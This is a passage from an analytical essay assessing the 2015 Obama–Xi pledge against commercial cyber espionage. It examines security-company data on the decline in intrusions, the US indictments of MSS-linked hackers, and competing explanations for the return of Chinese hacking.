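This suggests the pledge had a larger effect than FireEye's chart does. The companies measured different things, so they could both be right. The number of networks with an intruder inside might have fallen steadily from 2014 while infections dropped sharply in late 2015. Symantec's measure also has a weakness, because a count of malware would miss any Chinese group that stopped using it. The same report describes hackers abandoning specialised malware for ordinary administrative tools that are already on a victim's network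 or attract less suspicion there. But it would be quite a coincidence if many Chinese groups had made this switch within weeks of the summit.

Symantec also followed a group it called Buckeye, which had spied on American and British organisations for at least five years. In June 2015 Buckeye began breaking into political organisations in Hong Kong, and by March 2016 it was targeting Hong Kong almost exclusively. Symantec had no definite proof that the agreement caused this shift, which began three months before the pledge.

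US officials largely agreed that Chinese hacking had fallen. MIT Technology Review reported that National Security Agency director Michael Rogers testified to a decline in April 2016, and that CIA director John Brennan later said his colleagues were uncovering fewer attacks. According to Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*, John Carlin, the assistant attorney general who had overseen the 2014 indictment, confirmed FireEye's description of fewer but more focused attacks. These officials could draw on intelligence as well as customer data, so their agreement is some evidence of a decline, though they also served the administration that had negotiated the pledge.

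US officials were more cautious about compliance. In June 2016 a senior official told Reuters that the government was "still doing an assessment". Suzanne Spaulding of the Department of Homeland Security, who led a delegation to Beijing that month, said her Chinese counterparts knew the question was not settled. A *New York Times* report quoted by China Digital Times (2016) gives one reason for the caution. Intelligence officials said the PLA was stealing less for state-owned companies, but much of the hacking had moved to China's intelligence agencies, which could claim to be after national security secrets. That claim is hard to disprove when the target is, for example, a satellite design.

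Chua treats China's arrest of several hackers at American request as further evidence of good faith. He dates the arrests to the week after the agreement, but Segal's review of 2015 puts them shortly before Xi's visit. Chua's source is a *Washington Post* story from 9 October, so he may have confused the date of the story with the date of the arrests. If the arrests came before the summit, they were part of the bargaining and aren't evidence that China complied with the agreement.

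The later arrests are even weaker evidence about the theft pledge, because a government can pursue criminals while its own agencies go on stealing. In December 2015 China acknowledged that Chinese hackers were behind the OPM breach, and Chua mentions five arrests, but Beijing blamed criminals and denied any state role. American officials had in any case regarded that breach as ordinary spying. In 2017 Chinese police arrested people for selling the private data of Apple users, and others for developing malware called Fireball. China had already announced about 15,000 arrests for online crime in August 2015, before it made the pledge.

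### Did the pledge speed up the decline?

Chua agreed with FireEye that the decline began long before the agreement, but thought the agreement had accelerated it. He estimated the monthly figures by eye from FireEye's chart and compared the nine months before the agreement with the nine months after.

| Period | Active at start | Active at end | Absolute drop | Proportional drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
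| December 2014 to August 2015 | 35 | 15 | 20 | 57% |
| September 2015 to May 2016 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 70% |

In absolute terms, the decline slowed after the pledge, from about one and a half compromises a month to about half a compromise a month on Chua's trend lines. He relies on the proportional figures instead, which is reasonable because a lower count has less room to fall.

But the proportional result depends heavily on where he divides the two periods. Neither period includes the drop from 15 to 10 between August and September 2015. That drop belongs in the period before the pledge, because the count had already reached about 10 by the start of September. Including it there gives a fall from 35 to 10, or 71 per cent, over the nine months from December to September, compared with 70 per cent over the next eight months. The monthly declines are then about 13 and 14 per cent, and the acceleration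 almost disappears.

The final figure, three active compromises in May 2016, is also very small, and an estimate read off a printed chart could easily be wrong by one or two. If four were active, the second drop would be 60 per cent, and if five were active it would be 50 per cent, less than the 57 per cent in Chua's first period.

Chua also found that the monthly figures became steadier after September 2015, and took this as a sign that the agreement had stabilised Chinese behaviour. But much of this steadiness could come from the lower numbers alone. If intrusions occurred independently and at random, a monthly count averaging 50 would typically vary by about seven, and one averaging five by about two.

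Chua looked for support in Hackmageddon, a public log of cyberattacks worldwide. The monthly average of logged attacks rose by 16 per cent in 2015 but by only 4 per cent in 2016, which could mean that China had cut back. But the log covers attackers of every kind and nationality, so he had to assume that everyone outside China behaved much as before.

FireEye's figures are consistent with a decline that continued at the same proportional rate after the pledge. The pledge may still have had an effect, because without it the decline might have stopped at 10 or reversed.

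### Fewer intrusions, or fewer detections?

FireEye could only count the intrusions it found:

detected cases = real cases × share detected

Suppose there were 35 real cases in December 2014 and FireEye found them all. If there were still 35 the following August but FireEye found only 43 per cent of them, its chart would show 15. The hackers would appear to have cut their activity by more than half, when they had only become better at hiding it. Segal warned more generally that failing to find evidence of something doesn't show that it isn't there.

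Some hackers did become harder to find. FireEye described one group that replaced many of its tools after a report exposed one of them in late 2014, and some of the new tools were designed to avoid detection. But CrowdStrike said that the intruders it blocked in October 2015 had not changed their usual methods or servers, and FireEye found another group that used the same tools from mid-2014 to June 2016 to attack chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States. A 2019 commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations expressed surprise that Chinese hackers were "loud and clumsy" again.

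Better hiding is also unlikely to explain a fall this large. The share of intrusions detected would have had to fall to about a fourteenth of its earlier level for the count to drop from 70 to five if the real number had not changed. A smaller drop in detection would still exaggerate the fall. If the share detected had halved, a real fall from 70 to 10 would have looked like a fall from 70 to five.

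FireEye acknowledged that what it saw depended on who its customers were, but it did not report how many networks it was watching each month. If hackers moved to companies that used another security firm, FireEye's count would fall even if the hacking continued.

A less obvious problem is that the chart must count a long intrusion again in every month it lasted. FireEye found 262 compromises in 40 months, or between six and seven a month, yet the chart shows 60 or 70 active at the peak. McClatchy (2018) likewise describes 72 "concurrent" cases at the 2013 peak. Chua's trend line implies an average of roughly 40 active compromises a month, or about 1,600 monthly entries over 40 months, which suggests that each compromise appears in about six months of the chart on average. This is an inference from estimated figures, but it fits the long intrusions that Mandiant had described.

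Because an intrusion is counted in every month it remains active, the monthly count can fall even if hackers break in just as often. Ten new intrusions a month, each lasting six months, produce 60 active intrusions at any time. If companies learn to expel intruders within a month, only 10 will be active. American companies had good reason to look harder for intruders after the *APT1* report, so better defence may account for some of the decline. Some intrusions counted in the months after the pledge had also begun before it, as FireEye's own dated cases show.

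FireEye's counts for the last months are probably too low, because some intrusions had not yet been found. Investigators had at least 17 months to find an intrusion from December 2014 before FireEye published its study in June 2016, but only weeks to find one from May 2016. If six compromises were active that May and FireEye had found three, the true fall since September would be 40 per cent, not 70. This bias affects the period after the pledge most and can explain little of the decline in 2014.

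Some hackers had also turned to other countries. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, reported that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries rose nearly threefold in the first seven months of 2016. One of its researchers told Reuters that a group called Mirage had ended a series of attacks on the American energy sector and was now targeting government offices in Russia and other former Soviet republics. About 70 per cent of FireEye's cases were American, so a shift like this would appear as a decline in its data, though American companies would still have benefited from it.

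The published figures can't be used to measure any of these problems, so the fall of more than 90 per cent should not be taken literally. But Chinese hacking of American companies very probably did fall. FireEye, Symantec and eventually CrowdStrike all reported a decline, though they had different customers and used different methods, and intelligence officials with their own sources agreed.

### Why the numbers fell

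Publicity alone does not seem to have been enough. Mandiant exposed Unit 61398 in February 2013, but FireEye's count was still above 70 in April 2014. The count began to fall around the time of the May 2014 indictment and fell fastest in the summer of 2015, after Obama signed the sanctions order. Kevin Mandia, Mandiant's founder and later FireEye's chief executive, credited the combination of the report, the indictment and the threat of sanctions. Alperovitch put more weight on sanctions, and thought Xi most feared punishment of the companies that had benefited from the theft.

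The timing fits events inside China almost as well. FireEye noted that Xi took charge of a new internet security body in February 2014 and set up a military research centre for cyber intelligence in June, a month after the indictment. He was also trying to stop officers from using state resources for their own purposes. In January 2015 China placed 16 senior officers under investigation, some for selling ranks and positions.

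Hacking for companies, such as the database work that Unit 61398 allegedly did for a state-owned enterprise, may have been one of these sidelines. James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told MIT Technology Review that China was keeping the agreement because it wanted to modernise the PLA and reduce corruption. He thought that losing commercial hacking mattered little to China as a whole, although it was a large loss for particular companies and army units. This would help explain how Xi could make the promise without giving up much.

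Military reform could have reduced hacking simply by disrupting the hackers' work. China created its Strategic Support Force, which brought the army's cyber units under one command, on 31 December 2015. FireEye's count had already fallen to 10 or fewer by then, so the new command cannot have caused most of the decline, but preparing for it may have contributed. Alperovitch said that China was relocating the hackers, and Mike Oppenheim of FireEye told FCW that the reorganisation might have caused an "administrative lull". Such a decline would end once the units had settled in.

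Greg Austin of the EastWest Institute, a think tank, questioned how much of the earlier theft had been commercial. He suggested that Chinese hackers used to take everything they could and sort through it later. A team looking for the design of a solar panel, which can have military uses, might also take the manufacturer's price lists. More selective hacking would then reduce apparent commercial theft even if Beijing's aims had not changed. This may be true of some cases, but it does not easily explain the thefts of executives' emails and legal advice described in the 2014 indictment.

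The American and Chinese explanations can also be combined. Goldsmith (2016), who had been sceptical of the agreement, conceded in *U.S. Attribution of China’s Cyber-Theft Aids Xi’s Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts* that the hacking had fallen. He doubted that American threats had frightened Beijing into cutting back, since neither the actual nor the threatened penalties had been very large. He suggested that American accusations had shown Xi what parts of his own military were doing without permission, and so helped him bring them under control. Carlin had made a similar point in December 2015, remarking that not everyone in the Chinese government may have known what their colleagues were doing. This would explain why such a large decline followed fairly mild American measures. But it rests on guesses about what Xi knew, which the published evidence does not test.

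The decline began more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge is the least likely of the possible causes to have started it. Daniel McWhorter of FireEye thought China could accept the agreement because it had already changed direction. The negotiations may still have contributed to the drop in the summer of 2015, since a government about to make a promise has reason to start keeping it early. Symantec's figures suggest a further effect after the summit, which FireEye's chart neither confirms nor rules out.

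## When did intrusions return, and did they break the promise?

Chinese hackers never entirely stopped breaking into American companies, so there is no single date on which the intrusions returned. Security companies began reporting renewed activity in 2017, and US officials began accusing China of breaking its promise in 2018. Some of the thefts they publicised happened before China made the promise in September 2015, so the date of each theft matters more than the date it was announced.

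### From the first signs to an official accusation

The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Foreign Economic Espionage in Cyberspace* (2018) lists early signs that intrusions were returning. During 2017 the group APT10 targeted engineering, telecommunications and aerospace companies worldwide by breaking into the firms that ran their computer systems. Researchers linked Chinese hackers to a back door in CCleaner, a popular computer clean-up program, that let them target Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Intel. In November the accounting firm PwC reported that a group called KeyBoy, previously active in Asia, was turning to Western organisations, probably for corporate espionage. FireEye saw another group, TEMP.Periscope, sharply increase its attacks on maritime and engineering targets in early 2018.

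Even so, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center judged that Chinese activity was lower than before the pledge. Most of the detected operations against private industry targeted defence contractors cleared for classified work, or technology and communications firms whose products support government and private networks. These are natural targets for national security espionage. The Diplomat's *Did the Obama-Xi Cyber Agreement Work?* drew on Herbert Lin's Lawfare analysis to suggest that the pledge may have had its intended effect of limiting the kind of spying Obama had complained about. That reading is reasonable, but only most of the operations fit this pattern, and some of the others may have broken the promise.

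The US Trade Representative made the first formal accusation in March 2018 under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the United States to impose tariffs in response to foreign practices that the Trade Representative finds unfair. The Trade Representative concluded that China conducts and supports intrusions into American companies' networks to get trade secrets and sensitive commercial information. The findings also included a claim that China had violated the 2015 agreement, as Mitchell (2018) reported in *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*. But the Trade Representative cited only one specific example from after 2015, an indictment of employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security company.

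The Section 301 findings are better evidence of a long-running practice than of a breach of the 2015 agreement. The investigation had to establish whether Chinese practices were unfair and harmed American commerce, and thefts from before 2015 could help show that they were and did. The administration also wanted to impose tariffs, and the findings gave it legal grounds.

Other officials were more cautious. In July the State Department told Mitchell that it was "closely monitoring" China's compliance, and cited no specific violation. Christopher Painter, previously the department's top cyber official, said the trade report did not clearly show that China had broken the agreement. James Lewis, who had recently visited Beijing, went further, saying "most people think [the 2015 deal] is holding." Painter pointed out that Washington could formally notify China of a violation or impose sanctions.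 Washington had not publicly done either under the agreement.

On the third anniversary of the pledge, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, published a review of China's promises to the United States, Australia and Germany. ASPI used public reports and interviews with officials and security companies. Segal writes in *Is China Still Stealing Western Intellectual Property?* that the review found China "clearly, or likely to be, in breach" in all three cases. Segal, who wrote the American section, thought the hackers had become more selective and skilful. He argued that the right measure was the damage to American economic interests, not the number of attacks. Damage is a sensible way to judge whether the agreement was worthwhile, but even one small theft could break the promise.

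ASPI's *Hacking for ca$h* (2018) reaches a stronger verdict on Germany and Australia than its evidence supports. For Germany, the summary cites an industry survey in which 53 per cent of companies reported being affected by cyber espionage, but it does not give China's share. The German Interior Ministry did name China as a main source of espionage, alongside Russia and Iran. For Australia, the summary mentions an attack on a university and a theft revealed in 2012, five years before the Australian pledge. Two months after ASPI's report, Fairfax Media and Channel Nine gave a more specific account, according to *Surge in China theft of Australia company secrets* (2018). They reported that attacks on Australian companies had risen sharply that year, and held the MSS responsible for a campaign known as Cloud Hopper.

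Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency gave the clearest official judgement in November 2018, when he was asked whether China was violating the agreement: "We think they are." He acknowledged that compliance was "not black and white", but thought China was by then "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. The South China Morning Post's *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?* reported that he also said attacks had fallen "dramatically" since 2015. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman replied that the accusations had no factual basis.

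Joyce's statement is stronger evidence than the trade findings because he had access to intelligence and volunteered a fact that helped China's case. But he did not identify a theft that broke the promise, so nobody outside the government could check his judgement against the terms. Later that month the Trade Representative updated the March findings and concluded that China had not fundamentally changed its practices.

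### The dates of the charged thefts

US prosecutors gave more detail than other officials. Their charges describe specific victims and often specific files, so readers can apply the four conditions for a breach: theft of business data, state involvement, a commercial purpose and a date after the pledge. The charges remain accusations, and none of the Chinese defendants in the five cases below has stood trial in the United States.

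In November 2017 prosecutors in Pittsburgh charged three men from Boyusec, a company in Guangzhou, with hacking three businesses between 2011 and May 2017. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Three Chinese Hackers Who Work At Internet Security Firm*, the hackers secretly began forwarding the email of a prominent Moody's Analytics employee in about 2011, and one of them read it in 2013 and 2014. In 2015 they took about 407 gigabytes of data from the German engineering company Siemens. The department does not give the month, so this theft could have come before or after the pledge.

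The theft from Trimble, an American maker of positioning technology, matters most. Between December 2015 and March 2016, the hackers allegedly took at least 275 megabytes of data, about 1/1,500 of the amount taken from Siemens. The data included trade secrets about a product that would improve location data on mobile devices. Prosecutors said that hundreds of the files would help a competitor build a similar product without spending millions of dollars on research.

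This may be the navigation software case in FireEye's 2016 study, since the technology and dates are similar. FireEye could not confirm that any data had left the network, but prosecutors allege that the hackers took business data of obvious commercial value after the pledge.

The Chinese government's role remains unproven. Prosecutors did not allege that it was involved, although the Council on Foreign Relations' *Indictment of APT 3 threat actors* (2017) reports that analysts believed Boyusec worked for the MSS. Painter wanted to know whether the administration could show that the state itself had acted, rather than people "associated" with the government. China broke its promise within about six months if the MSS ordered the Trimble theft, but if Boyusec stole the files on its own account, its other work for the MSS would not by itself put China in breach.

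**The Jiangsu officers.** The case announced in October 2018 has the opposite weakness. Prosecutors charged two officers of the MSS's Jiangsu branch, along with hackers and company insiders who allegedly worked for them. They had targeted a turbofan engine that a French and an American company were developing for commercial airliners. A Chinese state-owned company was trying to develop a comparable engine at the time. A clearer commercial motive is hard to find, and the officers worked directly for the state.

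But the charged conduct ran from January 2010 to May 2015, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Intelligence Officers and Their Recruited Hackers and Insiders Conspired to Steal*. The conduct ended when a parts manufacturer in Oregon found and removed the malware, four months before the pledge. The case is evidence of what the MSS had been willing to do before the pledge, but not that it broke the pledge. The department presented it as the third case since September involving Jiangsu state security. That count could suggest a sudden wave of hacking, although one of the other two cases concerned a US Army recruit accused of acting as an unregistered agent.

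One of the hackers also allegedly gave the group's malware to a friend, who used it to attack a San Diego technology company for more than a year and a half. Prosecutors said the pair did this for their own criminal purposes. An investigator who found only the malware could have mistaken a private crime for a state operation.

On 20 December 2018, prosecutors charged Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, two alleged members of APT10. The men worked for the company Huaying Haitai and acted with the Tianjin branch of the MSS, according to IELR Blog's *U.S. Indicts 2 Chinese Hackers Associated with the Chinese Government* (2018). The group's campaigns ran from about 2006 to 2018. The hackers broke into managed service providers, which store data and run computer systems for other companies, and then stole from those companies. The victims included companies in banking, medical equipment, packaging, cars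 and mining.

In this case, Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein quoted China's pledge and explicitly said that the charged activity violated it (*Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*). His claim has reasonable support on three of the conditions. Prosecutors tied the hackers to the MSS, accused them of stealing confidential business information, and said that the intrusions continued into 2018 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged*).

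The purpose of each theft is harder to establish. Hackers who breach a service provider can reach a defence contractor and a packaging company on the same day, so an accuser needs to know which client's files they wanted and why. Rosenstein relied mainly on the victims' industries as evidence of purpose. In Axios' *DOJ indicts 2 Chinese agents for hacking U.S. organizations* (2018), Ben Read, an intelligence manager at FireEye, said his company had seen APT10 carry out a great deal of economic espionage, including an attack on a pharmaceutical firm. He expected an indictment to pause the group's operations at most.

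**The Guangdong hackers.** In July 2020 prosecutors charged Li Xiaoyu and Dong Jiazhi over a hacking campaign that had lasted more than ten years and continued into 2020. The two worked with the MSS's Guangdong branch and also hacked for personal profit, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged*. A federal prosecutor quoted in OCCRP's *Chinese Hackers Indicted for Stealing U.S. Data on COVID-19 Vaccine* said the ministry had assisted them. John Demers, the assistant attorney general for national security, accused China of giving criminals a safe haven in return for their being "on call" to the state.

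This case resembles the earlier example of a contractor who spies for the MSS by day and steals for himself at night. Whether China broke its promise depends on whether the MSS helped with the private thefts or merely tolerated them. Prosecutors alleged that the men had searched vaccine developers' networks for weaknesses. Despite some headlines, the charges do not establish that they stole vaccine research. China's Foreign Ministry had already dismissed claims of vaccine hacking as "absurd", Fortune (2020) reported.

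**The Hainan group.** A year later, prosecutors charged four Chinese nationals over intrusions at dozens of companies, universities and government bodies between 2011 and 2018 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Four Chinese Nationals Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged*). FireEye had called the same group TEMP.Periscope, and its observations in 2017 and early 2018 independently support the claim that the group was active after the pledge. Prosecutors said the group also sought information that could help Chinese state-owned companies win foreign contracts, such as railway projects, which is plainly a commercial purpose. To show that the group broke the pledge, an accuser would still need to show that it took such information after September 2015.

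| Case | Charged | Alleged conduct | Main gap in the case for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boyusec, theft from Trimble | November 2017 | December 2015 to March 2016 | No charge of state involvement |
| Jiangsu officers | October 2018 | January 2010 to May 2015 | Ended before the pledge |
| APT10 | December 2018 | About 2006 to 2018 | Commercial purpose largely inferred from the victims' industries |
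| Guangdong hackers | July 2020 | More than ten years, into 2020 | Unclear which thefts the state supported |
| Hainan group | July 2021 | 2011 to 2018 | Clearly commercial thefts not dated to after the pledge |

### Was the promise broken?

The best-known doubts came from CNAS's *Careful what you wish for*, published in April 2018, a few weeks after the first Section 301 findings. It found fairly limited evidence of intrusions since 2015 that "obviously or blatantly" contravened the agreement. CNAS thought Chinese groups were exploiting leeway in the agreement's wording, and did not conclude that Beijing had reformed. It expected more capable hackers to keep attacking the most valuable targets.

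CNAS wrote before the APT10 charges considerably strengthened the case against China. To show purpose, Rosenstein mainly pointed out that many of the victims worked in industries listed in "Made in China 2025", a state plan to develop ten advanced manufacturing sectors. If a government announces that it wants to lead an industry and its hackers then steal that industry's civilian technology, the simplest explanation is that the government wants to help its own companies.

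This is stronger evidence when the theft closely matches the plan. The ten sectors include aerospace, ships and information technology, which any military intelligence service would also want to spy on, so a hacker with purely military aims would hit many companies in them. The jet engine case is much more persuasive because the stolen technology matched a specific product that a state-owned company was trying to build. An attack on a packaging maker may also be better evidence than one on an aerospace firm, even though packaging is not one of the ten sectors, because it has less obvious military value.

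The pledge also covers theft meant to help whole "commercial sectors", and a state plan to make Chinese manufacturers more competitive fits those words well, even if Beijing could still argue that technological self-sufficiency is a matter of national security.

It is also easier to show that China probably broke the promise at least once than to prove which theft broke it. Suppose Chinese groups stole data from 20 companies after the pledge, and each theft had only a 10 per cent chance of meeting all the conditions for a breach. If the chances were independent, the probability of at least one breach would be 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88 per cent. They are not independent, because a mistake about whether a group worked for the MSS would affect every theft by that group. But the charges since 2018 involve several groups and several provincial branches of the ministry, so one such mistake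 would not undermine them all.

China very probably broke the promise, most likely by 2017 and perhaps as early as the winter of 2015–16. None of the five cases clearly shows a single dated theft that met all four conditions, so this conclusion rests on the public evidence taken together. CNAS was right that proof of a blatant violation was scarce in April 2018. But Joyce's judgement that China had gone beyond the agreement is more convincing than Beijing's blanket denial, because it fits the later charges and the reports of several security companies.

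### Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon

The Chinese operations that most alarmed Washington in the 2020s were largely outside the agreement. In May 2023, Microsoft exposed a group it called Volt Typhoon. US agencies said in February 2024 that the group had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. They believed it was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war with the United States. This is arguably more dangerous than stealing a company's designs, but it is not theft for commercial advantage, which is what the agreement prohibited.

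The Salt Typhoon campaign against telephone and internet companies became public in 2024. The FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that November that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mainly in government and politics. The agencies said the hackers had also copied information about wiretaps that US courts had ordered. Although the hackers broke into companies, they wanted information about the companies' customers, which makes this security espionage.

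Counting every attack on an American company as a breach would wrongly include both campaigns. Volt Typhoon is relevant to the UN report that Obama and Xi had welcomed, which included a peacetime rule against attacking critical infrastructure. But the agencies described access that would make an attack possible, not an attack that had already caused damage.

### Chipmakers and AI developers

The same problem affects recent counts of Chinese hacking. CrowdStrike reported that China-linked activity rose by 150 per cent in 2024, but its figure covers espionage of every kind. Investigations that identify what the hackers took are more useful. In 2022 the security company Cybereason described a campaign that had run since at least 2019 against manufacturers in North America, Europe and Asia. It attributed the campaign to Winnti, a Chinese group it considered state-backed, and said the hackers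 had taken blueprints, formulas and manufacturing data. If Cybereason was right about the group, the campaign is a strong candidate for a breach several years after the pledge, though some of the victims worked in defence.

Chip designs are an obvious target because China wants to reduce its dependence on foreign semiconductors. In 2020 the Taiwanese security company CyCraft reported that hackers it linked to China had broken into at least seven Taiwanese chip companies over the previous two years, looking for chip designs, source code and the software kits that customers use to build products. The Dutch newspaper *NRC* later reported that the same group, known as Chimera, had access to the network of the Dutch chipmaker NXP from late 2017 to early 2020 and took chip designs. The dates and the stolen material support an accusation that China broke its promise, but the published evidence that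 its government was involved is weaker. Advanced chips also have military uses, so stealing their designs could serve both military and commercial purposes.

The attacks on chip companies continued. Proofpoint, another security company, identified three Chinese state-sponsored groups that sent deceptive emails to Taiwanese semiconductor firms between March and June 2025. It thought the campaigns probably reflected Beijing's wish to be self-sufficient in chips. The emails are good evidence that Chinese groups were interested in the industry, but Proofpoint did not show that they had stolen any designs.

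There is less public evidence of successful state hacking against AI developers. OpenAI said in October 2024 that a suspected Chinese group had sent its employees malicious emails, which its security systems blocked. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had succeeded in a few cases. The group misused Anthropic's product rather than hacking the company, and the report did not establish that the group wanted business secrets for Chinese companies.

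Some of the best-documented losses of AI technology involved no network intrusion. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres, which he had copied while he worked there. The next month Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. Neither case by itself shows a breach of the 2015 pledge, although an American official could fairly call both theft of valuable technology. Ding already had access to Google's files, and Anthropic accused private companies, not the Chinese state.

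## Why did the restraint not last?

At a regular private meeting of American and Chinese officials and academics on cybersecurity in November 2017, the American side expressed concern about "backsliding" on the pledge. Segal (2017), in *An Update on U.S.-China Cybersecurity Relations*, took this as a mild warning. He wrote that the news had been good until the previous month, but that Chinese hackers now seemed to be going after dual-use technologies that the agreement might not cover.

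The trade war cannot be the whole explanation, because American tariffs on Chinese goods under Section 301 took effect in July 2018, eight months after the warning.

### When cheating pays

A government thinking of secretly breaking a promise can weigh what it would gain against what it expects to pay. Cheating pays when

gain > chance of being caught and blamed × penalty

Catching the intruder is not enough, because a victim who cannot name the state behind an intrusion has nobody to punish.

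Suppose, using invented numbers, that a stolen design is worth 50 to a state and the chance of being caught and blamed is 40 per cent. If the state expects a penalty of 200 when caught, its expected loss is 0.4 × 200 = 80, which is more than the design is worth. Two years later, investigators are just as good, but the state has seen its accuser let earlier cases pass and now expects a penalty of only 50. Its expected loss falls to 0.4 × 50 = 20, so the theft becomes worthwhile. Better detection alone could not deter the theft, because even if the state were certain to be caught, its expected loss would be 50, no more than the gain.

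Most explanations for the return of Chinese hacking each concern one part of this formula. Industrial policy raises the gain from hacking. Handing the work to a more careful agency lowers the chance of being caught, and vague wording in the agreement lowers the chance of being blamed. The penalty shrinks if Washington stops threatening sanctions, or if it has already imposed most of the punishment for other reasons.

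The formula simplifies by treating the state as a single decision-maker. In CSIS's *Moving Forward with the Obama-Xi Cybersecurity Agreement*, Lewis wrote in 2015 that local PLA units stole commercial secrets for private income, selling them to Chinese companies for cash or favours. An officer who does this keeps the gain while his country bears the penalty, so he may steal even when the theft is bad for China.

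### Six explanations and their dates

Each explanation implies something about when the hacking should have returned, and most imply something about who should have been doing it.

| Explanation | When hacking should return | Who should be hacking |
|---|---|---|
| The sanctions threat lost force | Once Beijing doubted that Washington would act, so possibly before the tariffs | Any group |
| Hacking moved from the PLA to the MSS | Before the tariffs, with little or no gap after the pledge | The MSS and its contractors |
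| Industrial policy kept demand high | No particular date | Groups seeking technologies in state plans |
| Tariffs and export controls left less to lose | After mid-2018 | Any group |
| Vague wording allowed cheating at the edges | From the start | Groups with a plausible security purpose |
| Restraint was a pause for reorganisation | Before the tariffs, once the new command had settled | Mainly the PLA |

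The transfer of commercial hacking to the Ministry of State Security (MSS) fits best, because it explains both when the hacking took place and who did it. *Attribution by Indictment*, an article on the hacking charges, cites a *Washington Post* report of 30 November 2015 whose headline described China shifting commercial hacking to a civilian agency, but gives no further detail. The alleged theft from Trimble began the next month. US prosecutors named the MSS in four of the five cases they brought between 2017 and 2021, and analysts linked the Boyusec hackers in the fifth to the ministry.

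Kozy (2022), a security company founder who previously worked for the FBI and CrowdStrike, gives several reasons in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* why Beijing might have preferred the MSS. PLA units used methods that were easy to detect, and American firms had repeatedly exposed them. The MSS could hire hackers who did not want to live in army dormitories or do physical training, and using contractors made official involvement easier to deny. The ministry also ran the centre that reviews software for the Chinese government, which gave it early knowledge of security flaws. Kozy says that a contractor for its Hainan branch exploited one such flaw a month before a Chinese company publicly reported it.

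These advantages lower the chance of being caught. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), a report to the US Congress, likewise found that the MSS ran most of China's cyber espionage and often used contractors. It noted that a decade earlier, American analysts had ridiculed Chinese hackers as sloppy.

However, the MSS's Jiangsu officers had allegedly been stealing jet engine technology since 2010, so the pledge was not what led the ministry to take up commercial theft. Kozy infers from the timing that the ministry probably inherited the PLA's espionage work when the army began its reforms. Such a handover would not explain why Xi allowed the theft to continue. He may have wanted only to discipline the army, not to restrain the MSS. Or he may have meant the promise more broadly but failed to enforce it on a ministry that, according to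 Kozy, ignores its contractors' private crimes in return for intelligence.

The fading threat of sanctions helps explain why nobody stopped the hacking. Soon after the summit, Lewis wrote that it had given Washington "unique leverage" and that White House officials expected some backsliding. He suggested a few timely sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals that had benefited from hacking. By July 2018, the United States had not publicly imposed any under the agreement. In November 2022, the Commission was still asking Congress to require the Treasury to use Obama's 2015 order against Chinese entities involved in state-sponsored theft.

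Some Chinese specialists were also watching how the United States responded to other hackers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Continued Importance of the U.S.-China Cyber Dialogue* (2017) describes a meeting in Beijing that January, soon after the United States had accused Russia of hacking the Democratic National Committee. Several Chinese participants thought the American response was too late and too mild to deter anyone. One noted that the United States had called the hacking a threat to democratic institutions but had only expelled some diplomats and imposed sanctions. The participants were not speaking for their government, so their comments are modest evidence that Beijing expected a weak response, though they do predate the reported return of commercial hacking.

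The idea of a pause also roughly fits the timing. According to Margin Research's *China's Cyber Operations*, the merger of the PLA's cyber units continued throughout 2016, so they might have been ready to resume in 2017. FireEye analysts, writing in The Cipher Brief early that year, noted that China "did not fire its hackers" and could return to its old level of activity, more stealthily, whenever it chose. But the hackers in the later trade-secret cases mostly worked with the MSS, which was not part of the army's reorganisation. PLA units may appear less often in those cases because they hid better or because prosecutors found them harder to identify. On the public evidence, though, the reorganisation explains the lull better than it explains the return.

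Industrial policy cannot explain the change by itself, because China adopted "Made in China 2025" a few months before the pledge and kept it throughout the lull, but it does explain why the temptation to steal technology persisted. Some analysts had expected economic development to reduce that temptation. Gary Brown and Christopher Yung argued in *Evaluating the US-China Cybersecurity Agreement, Part 3*, published in The Diplomat in January 2017, that Chinese companies now had valuable secrets of their own to protect, and that China's reputation for theft was deterring foreign companies that might have opened research centres there. The FireEye analysts added that the Soviet Union had stolen technology on a large scale and still fallen behind. These are sensible arguments for long-term restraint, but they carry less weight with officials who need a particular technology, such as an engine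 design, within the year.

The agreement's wording was as vague in 2015 as in 2017, so it cannot explain why hacking increased, although it may have influenced what the hackers took. Segal described dual-use targets, which one would expect hackers to choose if they wanted to be able to argue that they had not broken the agreement. Brown and Yung noted that China called the deal a "consensus" at home, which may imply more freedom to interpret it than "agreement" does.

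Only the tariff explanation requires the hacking to return after mid-2018, and the signs from 2017 count against it. Even if Beijing saw the dispute coming, that would be a poor explanation for a theft that began in December 2015. The FireEye analysts did predict that a trade showdown would draw Chinese hackers to well-connected American companies, and they had already seen hackers read executives' messages to trade officials, but that is spying on trade policy rather than stealing a product design.

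Tariffs may still have made restraint harder to restore. A penalty deters a state only to the extent that the state can avoid it by behaving well, so if Beijing expected the tariffs to stay whatever its hackers did, it had less reason to restrain them. The Diplomat warned in August 2018 that China could end the "lull" if it felt cheated or pressured. American controls on advanced chips, which broadened greatly in October 2022, also made stolen chip designs more valuable.

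### The dialogues and the hotline

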